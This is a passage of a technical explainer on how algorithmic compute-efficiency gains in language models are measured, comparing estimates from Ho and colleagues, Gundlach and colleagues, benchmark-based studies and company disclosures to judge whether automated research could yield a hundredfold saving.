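# Compute efficiency gains in AI: what the record shows and whether automated research could produce a hundredfold jump

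## How savings in compute are measured

Compute efficiency in AI describes how much computation a developer needs to produce a model of a given ability. Since 2012, developers have greatly reduced that amount by designing better neural networks, improving training methods and cleaning up the text they train on. The rate of improvement matters to companies and governments because it affects how soon a fixed stock of chips will yield a more capable system, and how soon a rival with fewer chips can copy one. Some people expect AI systems that do AI research to cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 or more in a short time. Judging that claim requires first defining which quantity of computation would fall by that factor.

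Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a standard approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A small network with 29 million parameters, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 million times the small network's total.

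### Loss and scaling laws

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the network's parameters to predict each next token in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor, because a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it. In post-training, developers then use further examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to turn the predictor into a model that can solve problems and follow instructions.

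Pretraining loss measures how well a model, before any further training, predicts text held out of its training data. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, the score a model would get if it always split its probability evenly among 200 tokens that included the correct one. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 81.

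Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The simplest version is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. (Ho and colleagues start from a longer version, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which treats model size and data separately. It reduces to the short one when the developer balances the two well.)

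Savings in compute are worth so much because the exponent α is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for a modern network. With that value, halving the excess loss (the part above E) takes about 1,700 times as much compute, and a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the excess loss by only about a third.

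### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement reduces the compute needed for a fixed performance:

compute multiplier = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, at equal performance

Many papers call the multiplier the compute-equivalent gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses this term and defines it by the same ratio. On a graph with compute along the bottom and capability up the side, an improvement shifts the curve to the left, and the multiplier is the size of the shift.

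The experiments at MIT allow a worked example. Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the same web text. One was the LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, and the other was the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. With E set at 1.9, they fitted these curves for the excess loss:

- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

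To read off the multiplier, fix a level of loss and solve each equation for C, which gives C = (A / excess loss)^(1/α).

| Excess loss | LSTM needs | Transformer needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^15 FLOP | about 7 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP | about 25 |

Gundlach and colleagues themselves give 7.9 and 29. The rounding of the published exponents is enough to explain the difference.

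The two rows differ because the Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. A multiplier is the same at every level of performance only when the two curves are parallel. Otherwise, it has to be reported with the level at which it was measured. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes an image recognition case where the choice of level changed the estimated speed of progress by about a factor of ten.

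The same post raises a subtler problem, which is that the measured saving depends on the direction of the comparison. One can measure how much less compute the new method needs to match the old result, or how much more the old method needs to match the new result. The Transformer matches the table's LSTM run of 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP with about a seventh of the compute. With the full 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer reaches an excess loss of about 2.84, and on the fitted curve the LSTM would need about 14 times its original compute to match that. Both 7 and 14 are valid measures of the saving, but people often quote such figures without saying which comparison they made.

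Loss is also a limited measure, because it can be compared between models only on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure for the industry. The LessWrong writer Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better.

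Loss also leaves out the gains from post-training, as Kaplan points out, and these can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Researchers who want to include post-training in the measure use a capabilities index. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one numerical scale, so researchers can compare two models even if they never took the same test. However, the index depends on benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that developers can tune a model to do well on tests without improving it as much in ordinary use, and an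 index would then overstate the saving in compute.

### Savings that are not training savings

Training efficiency concerns the compute used to produce a model, and inference efficiency concerns the compute used each time someone runs it. A change can improve one while worsening the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models also take substantially more compute to run. A developer who reports a cheaper model may mean that it is cheaper to train or cheaper to run, and a company with many users may care more about running costs.

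If the price of a chip halves, the same training run costs half as much but takes just as many FLOP, so any estimate of algorithmic progress that starts from prices has to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes one such estimate, made by dividing out the fall in hardware prices and counting the remainder as algorithmic progress. A count of FLOP also misses some software improvements. FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the Transformer's main steps, saves time and energy but leaves the number of operations unchanged, so its multiplier in FLOP is 1.

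The old method could not have reached some abilities with any amount of compute. If its curve flattens out above the target, the ratio has no finite value, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as undefined. In practice, new abilities are hard to separate from savings in compute. Training a model to follow instructions looks like a new ability, and Gundlach and colleagues list it among the methods that make a model more useful without improving pretraining efficiency. Yet a small model with this training can match a much larger model without it on many tests, which gives a finite ratio. Whether such a gain counts as a saving depends on the test, which is one reason estimates that include post-training are hard to compare with those that leave it out.

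### Effective compute, catch-up and the frontier

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers accumulated since a fixed starting date, so it reflects both the amount of compute used and the savings from better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), gives the simplest case. If a later model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR's full definition of the increase is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. A hundredfold rise in effective compute is a weaker claim than a hundredfold saving, because a developer could achieve it with ten times the chips and a tenfold saving, or with 100 times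 the chips and no saving.

Algorithmic progress is the increase over time in performance per unit of compute, and the term covers two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is measured by how much compute previous methods would have needed to match the most capable models of the time.

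Catch-up progress tends to look faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates it at 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues found 3x a year for pretraining alone up to 2023. A reader objected in a comment that a few models drive the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods. The next developer to reach the same level then seems to have made a huge saving. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also inflates the apparent saving because the usual accounting omits the compute used for the larger model. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not help developers exceed that level with the same compute.

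At 16x to 60x a year, catch-up gains reach a factor of 100 in 14 to 20 months. By that measure, a hundredfold saving in under two years has already happened, and there would be little reason to dispute the claim that automated research could produce one. The dispute is about gains at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

### What a factor of 100 means

If separate gains multiply, a 100x gain takes two improvements of 10x, about seven of 2x, or about 25 of 1.2x. But if two changes remove the same waste, their combined gain will be smaller than the product of their separate gains.

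The time to 100x depends on the yearly rate, and estimates of that rate are far apart:

| Gain per year | Compute needed halves every | Time to 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 months | 17.5 years |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 2 years |
| 100x | 1.8 months | 1 year |
| 10,000x | 4 weeks | 6 months |

The first four rates come from the literature. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain at small scales of perhaps 20x in ten years, or roughly 1.3x a year. The 3x rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, and the 6x rate is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10x with post-training included, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. The last two rows show the rates that "within a year" and "within months" would require.

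There are two ways to get from the upper rows to the lower ones. One is a faster trend, in which improvements of the usual size arrive more often. For example, METR's threshold for a threefold acceleration is that effective compute grows as much in two years as it would in six at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Tripling the speed of a trend cubes its yearly factor, so 3x a year becomes 27x a year and reaches 100x in about 17 months.

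Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss on held-out code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so the steeper slope can't be converted directly into a compute multiplier.

A hundredfold gain can also come as a jump, when a single new method, or a package of methods introduced together, achieves in one training run what would have taken the best previous method 100 times the compute. Average rates are poor evidence about jumps. Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023 comes to about 22,000x in total, a little more than two successive factors of 100, and that total could have built up evenly or in a few large steps.

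The first question is whether a single discovery could produce a hundredfold saving in training compute, measured at the frontier against the best methods then in use. If not, the second question is whether smaller discoveries could come quickly enough, and their savings multiply well enough, to reach 100x within months.

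## The view that savings arrive steadily and multiply

On one view, a hundredfold saving can build up from many improvements, without any single great discovery. Researchers find many each year, most of them small, and each one reduces the compute still needed after the others, so the savings multiply. Together they cut compute needs several-fold a year, so ordinary work produces a hundredfold saving in a few years. Automated research would only have to speed up a process already under way. The evidence for this view comes from measurements going back to 2012 and developers' reports on their own models.

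### Early measurements

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. According to a review of this work by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed fell 44-fold. It took a little more than seven years, so the compute fell by a factor of 1.68 a year. Hernandez and Brown found a larger saving over a shorter time in machine translation, where a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute.

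In a 2022 study of image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula based on scaling laws to the performance of many models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, so efficiency rose about 2.5x a year. They attributed 25% to 70% of the total improvement to algorithms and most of the rest to larger computers.

Some software outside AI has improved at similar rates. A leading program for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7x a year. But a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that only 30% to 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many hardly improved at all.

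### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 230 of the models had all the information the analysis needed: a date, a parameter count, the amount of training text and a perplexity score on one of three standard text collections.

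Newer models usually had more compute as well as better algorithms, so the difficulty lies in separating the two. Ho and colleagues did it by adding a time term to the scaling law:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress to estimate. They left out the irreducible loss E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and found that this made little difference. Each year of progress shrinks each error term by a constant percentage, as if the developer had used more parameters and more text.

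The formula gives one halving time for the parameters needed, T_N = (α/a) · ln 2, and one for the text needed, T_D = (β/b) · ln 2. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the text needed halved every 13, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months. The actual estimate for compute is also 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

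The uncertainty is large. The paper's March 2024 version gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, and the later conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. At 8.4 months per halving, a hundredfold saving takes 4.7 years. At the ends of the wider interval, it takes just over one year or about 12 years.

The formula also assumes that progress is steady. To test this, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. When they chose 2017, estimated progress was much faster after the change than before it, but data from before 2017 are sparse. For the other years, the difference was usually small. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up but warned that their data could not rule out a weaker one. The record is therefore consistent with steady progress, but it is too noisy to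 rule out a fair amount of unevenness.

The Transformer gives some idea of how large a single step can be. Ho and colleagues put its compute multiplier at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They estimate total progress from 2014 to 2023 at about 22,000x, so the Transformer supplied about a fifth of it on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth. Dividing 22,000 by 7.2 leaves roughly 3,000x for everything else. On the steady view, this remainder is the product of many smaller improvements. But their method cannot identify those improvements, and Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the total to a few changes whose benefit grows with scale.

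Ho and colleagues are cautious about the total. They never observed a saving of 22,000x, or even 10,000x, between any two models in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make that comparison possible. They got the total by extending a fitted rate over nine years and assuming that an improvement helps as much at one scale as at another. But some tricks stop helping as models grow, and others help only once models are large.

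Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defends a version of the steady view against this problem. He gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, an architecture that activates only part of the network for each piece of text, saves 1.1x in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 10^25. Someone who compares models ten years apart could mistake the growth from 1.1x to 4x for new discoveries. Davidson guesses that AI companies instead measure their progress every few months, too short a time for the scale of training to change much. If he is right, scale-dependence does little to inflate the companies' internal figures, but it could still inflate an estimate fitted to a decade of published results.

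Even on Ho and colleagues' figures, savings contributed less to progress in this period than growth in physical compute. Algorithms contributed 22,000x, while the physical compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more text, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. They calculated these shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Most of the algorithmic share came from needing less text. It is unclear from the data whether developers had found better ways to learn from text or had found better text.

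### Estimates from benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and leave out post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers later models and measures ability by test results, so its estimate includes gains from post-training and from better data. Its scale of ability comes from one equation:

score = σ(s · (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then related ability to training compute F:

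C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the amount of ability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models within families, each trained by one developer in several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences within a family came from compute alone. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, this gives a saving of about 6x a year.

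The weak point is k, which rests on just 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving, most capable models | Yearly saving, models with the best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 8x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 4x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 30x |

In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute added less ability, which raises the equation's estimate of how much of the industry's progress came from better algorithms. The researchers distrusted this result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1x to 50x a year. The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and gives a central estimate of 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

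The equation also assumes that the saving is the same at every scale of compute, because the researchers had too little data to test whether it grows with scale. The result therefore supports a rate of several-fold a year, but it doesn't show whether many improvements produced that rate.

The same data cast some doubt on whether progress is steady. The researchers tested for a change in how fast the ability of the most capable models grew, and found that the rate almost doubled in spring 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models appeared. They treat the finding only as a reason for further study, because the test also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contained none.

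### Compute multipliers inside a company

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers. He measured them in money, so a multiplier of 2 halves the cost of reaching a given score. He wrote that small multipliers of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x turn up sometimes, and very large ones of about 10x are rare. He guessed that the total had reached about 4x a year, compared with the 1.68x that his team at OpenAI had published in 2020. Steven Byrnes quotes the essay at length in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

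One 2x improvement and four 1.2x improvements multiply to about 4.1x (2 × 1.2⁴), enough for a year of progress at 4x per year. At that rate, a 100x gain takes 3.3 years. A single 10x discovery equals 20 months of progress, so the time to 100x depends heavily on how rare such discoveries are.

Byrnes doubts that the total gain is as large as Amodei's rate of 4x a year implies. That rate compounds to about 16,000x over seven years, and Byrnes reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000x even with a slower start. A reader pointed out that Amodei had given 4x only as the current rate. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when more of the easy improvements were still available.

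Byrnes's explanation is that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. This is a real 1.5x improvement, and Amodei might record it as a compute multiplier. But an outsider who multiplies the company's growth in chips by its compute multipliers will count that improvement twice, because counting chips already treats the new ones as working as well as the old. In Byrnes's other example, a new chip can calculate quickly with less precise numbers. If engineers adapt the training method to use that feature and cut the cost by 1.3x, an outsider would already have credited the gain to hardware.

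Published figures on chip use fit this objection. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader listed the share of their chips' theoretical speed that developers reached in large training projects: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers worked hard to keep this share from falling as clusters grew, and it cannot exceed 100%, so gains of this kind cannot compound for long. Using chips more fully also leaves the number of FLOP unchanged. Amodei's 4x figure is a saving in money, so its closeness to Ho and colleagues' 3x is weak evidence that either is right.

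The amount of double-counting is unknown. Byrnes says he has never trained a large language model, and he infers what Amodei counted from one passage. Amodei can see his company's internal record but has not published a list of the multipliers.

Byrnes's own accounting still contains a large saving. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, an early language model. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the factors could be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient use of the chips and 8x from better data. Without the hardware, the product is 100x in seven years. Excluding the more efficient use of chips as well, since it saves no FLOP, leaves 40x, or 1.7x a year. The example shows that several kinds of improvement together have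 produced very large savings for small models, but it does not test whether such savings multiply, because Byrnes chose the factors as a plausible way to reach 600 and did not measure them separately.

### Catch-up estimates

Aaron Scher measured the fall in compute more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly saving at that level. The median across levels was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

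The savings behind these averages were about 2x a year at one level and about 30,000x at another. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. That roughly matches the pace of his 60x estimate.

In reply to the objection that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result, Scher removed both and repeated the analysis. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic conceded that his original claim was wrong, although he thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models. He still objected that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. He also objected that recent models score higher by reasoning at length, which takes compute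 that Scher's figures leave out.

By the end of the exchange, the two made similar predictions. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had used much the same method in an appendix, with a median of about 10x and a range of 2x to 400x, and described it as quite unreliable.

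These results are strong evidence that catch-up progress is faster than 3x a year when post-training is included. They are weaker evidence of steady progress at the frontier, because Scher deliberately counted gains from distillation.

### The training compute of recent Claude models

Evidence about the frontier is scarce because leading developers usually keep their training compute secret. Anthropic partly disclosed its own in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Claude models he put below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier, and public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, also attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). The totals include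 post-training, according to a clarification by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so Anthropic did not keep them low by leaving out reinforcement learning.

These totals are low compared with the older trend. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues took 10^25 FLOP as the size of a frontier training run and cited a doubling time of about six months for compute. Had that trend continued, a frontier run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026. Most Claude models used less than ten times the 2024 figure, which is under a quarter of that projection. If algorithms improved by 6x a year over the same 33 months, they contributed about 140x. On those assumptions, a hundredfold saving at the frontier has already happened, in under three years.

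This would reverse what Ho and colleagues found for the period up to 2023, when compute mattered more. Both claims can be true, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Kaplan was writing about capabilities, which post-training also improves.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but may leave out the most important ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind frontier models, argued that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic may also be unusual, since McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies use it for experiments as well as training.

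The disclosure is good evidence that larger training runs were not the main source of Anthropic's recent gains. It is much weaker evidence about how the savings arose, because Anthropic gave only totals. The savings could have come from dozens of small multipliers or from a few large changes, such as reinforcement learning and better training data.

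## The view that a few changes, larger scale and better data explain most of the record

Ho and colleagues estimated that compute efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If so, putting the old components back into a modern model should erase most of that gain. Gundlach and colleagues tried this and could account for only a small part of it. They concluded that most of the measured gain came from two past changes, whose benefits grew as developers trained with more compute. Others argue that better training data supplied much of what people call algorithmic progress. On either account, the many architectural refinements since 2017 did little to reduce the compute needed.

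### What the ablations found

An ablation removes or swaps one component of a model to measure what it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Modern Transformer" and a "Retro Transformer" that differed in four components: the function that sets how strongly each artificial neuron responds, the method of keeping the network's internal numbers in a workable range, the way the network represents word order, and the schedule for shrinking the training steps. They also compared Adam, the usual method for adjusting a Transformer's parameters, with an older method, SGD. No single change reduced the compute needed by as much as 4x. Adam and the newer method of keeping internal numbers in range each reduced it by about 2x, and most of the others reduced it by much less.

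Replacing an LSTM with the Retro Transformer reduced the compute needed by 4.69x, and replacing it with the Modern Transformer reduced it by 6.28x. (These figures come from the first version of the paper. The revised fit quoted earlier puts the second at 7.9x.) The refinements between the two Transformers therefore saved only about 1.3x. Multiplying the savings measured for each refinement separately would give 3.5x, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, so the savings overlap.

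For changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplied by the 6.28x, these give about 60x. Ho and colleagues' total is more than 350 times what Gundlach and colleagues could find at small scale.

### A lead that grows with compute

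Gundlach and colleagues tested whether scale explained the missing factor. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. These runs produced the fitted curves given earlier, with exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The Retro and Modern Transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate, and so did Transformers trained with Adam and with SGD. Within the range tested, the Modern Transformer's refinements and Adam seem to reduce the compute needed by a constant factor, whereas switching from LSTM to Transformer saves more as scale increases.

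The fitted curves show how much more. Let C be the Transformer's training compute and M the compute multiplier, so that an LSTM needs M · C to reach the same loss:

86.2 · C^(−0.093) = 39.7 · (M · C)^(−0.067)

Solving for M gives

M ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.388

The exponent 0.388 comes from dividing 0.093 by 0.067 and subtracting 1, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's lead by about 2.4. The lead grows from about 6x at 10^15 FLOP to about 90x at 10^18 and more than 3,000x at 10^22.

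The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and text should grow about equally, so the same developer would increase each roughly tenfold. Later work traced the error to the small scale of Kaplan's experiments, their incomplete count of parameters and their fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

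Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute this mistake wasted without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law was correct and worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives a compute saving from the correction of about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7x at 10^23. The correction saved little compute until training runs became large, which may be one reason nobody made it sooner.

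### How one switch can look like yearly progress

Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017, when its training runs used 10^18 FLOP. It never improved its algorithms again, but it increased training compute by 4.2x a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models. The fitted curves then give these figures:

| Year | Training compute | Compute an LSTM would need | Apparent saving |
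|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP | 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP | 91x |
| 2019 | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 280x |
| 2021 | 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 850x |
| 2023 | 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,600x |

The saving relative to an LSTM grew 28-fold in six years, or about 1.7x a year, although the developer discovered nothing after 2017. Comparing the same models with the 2017 Transformer would show no progress. Gundlach and colleagues make this point with a series of mixture-of-experts models. They assume that mixture of experts saves the same factor at every scale, so the saving stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers but grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

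It is less clear how far this effect inflated Ho and colleagues' estimate. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates and scales. If later Transformers did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the method should in principle find no progress. But the fitted formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, so a steeper curve for Transformers can show up as progress over time.

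Much of the measured efficiency gain depends on the growth in training compute. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress by 2025 at 21,400x relative to an LSTM. Forethought calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the total would have been 155x, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. At that slower rate, a hundredfold saving would take a little over seven years. Most of the 155x comes from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. If that switch was worth about 90x at that scale, everything since has added less than 2x.

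(The 20x in ten years quoted earlier, which Gundlach and colleagues give for 10^18 FLOP, is hard to reconcile with their own curves, on which the Transformer alone is worth more than four times as much.)

### How firm the total is

The paper has given two different totals for progress up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930x in the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They lowered this to 3,360x in a revision of November 2026, because they roughly halved their estimate for the Transformer:

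| Source of the saving | ICML version | Share | November 2026 revision | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer following Kaplan's rule | 725x | 74% | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 15% | 3.7x | 16% |
| Refinements that save a constant factor | 2.6x | 11% | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 6,930x | | 3,360x | |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for nearly 90% of the total. The unexplained factor in Ho and colleagues' 22,000x is about 3x in the ICML version and 6.5x in the revision. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from data selection, tokenizers or many small innovations they did not test.

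These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. Small errors in the exponents therefore become large errors in the result. If the fitted LSTM curve keeps its value at 10^17 FLOP but its exponent changes by just 0.003 in either direction, the Transformer's lead at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP falls to about 1,500x or rises to about 9,200x. Gundlach and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis gives a range of 485x to 35,860x.

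Gundlach and colleagues cite a lower estimate of the Transformer's advantage from Sanderson and colleagues, 20x to 50x for runs of about 10^19 FLOP. The fitted curves imply about 220x at that scale, and the refinements to the Transformer explain only about 1.3x of the difference. The curves may therefore overstate how quickly this advantage grows with scale, although 20x to 50x is still well above the 6x to 8x measured at the smallest scales.

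The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They put equal effort into tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both designs. They also removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and this cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they left out LSTM variants developed after 2018, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until recent work found only a small difference with the right settings.

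Gundlach and colleagues' evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Their Transformer exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found, and the LSTM's curve was clearly flatter. The closeness of their total to 22,000x deserves little weight. Byrnes observes that Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements that should account for some of Ho and colleagues' total, so a complete match would suggest an error.

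### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and judged them by how well they predicted it, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge made the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because the usual term "algorithmic progress" covers everything except compute and so makes new algorithms seem more important than they were.

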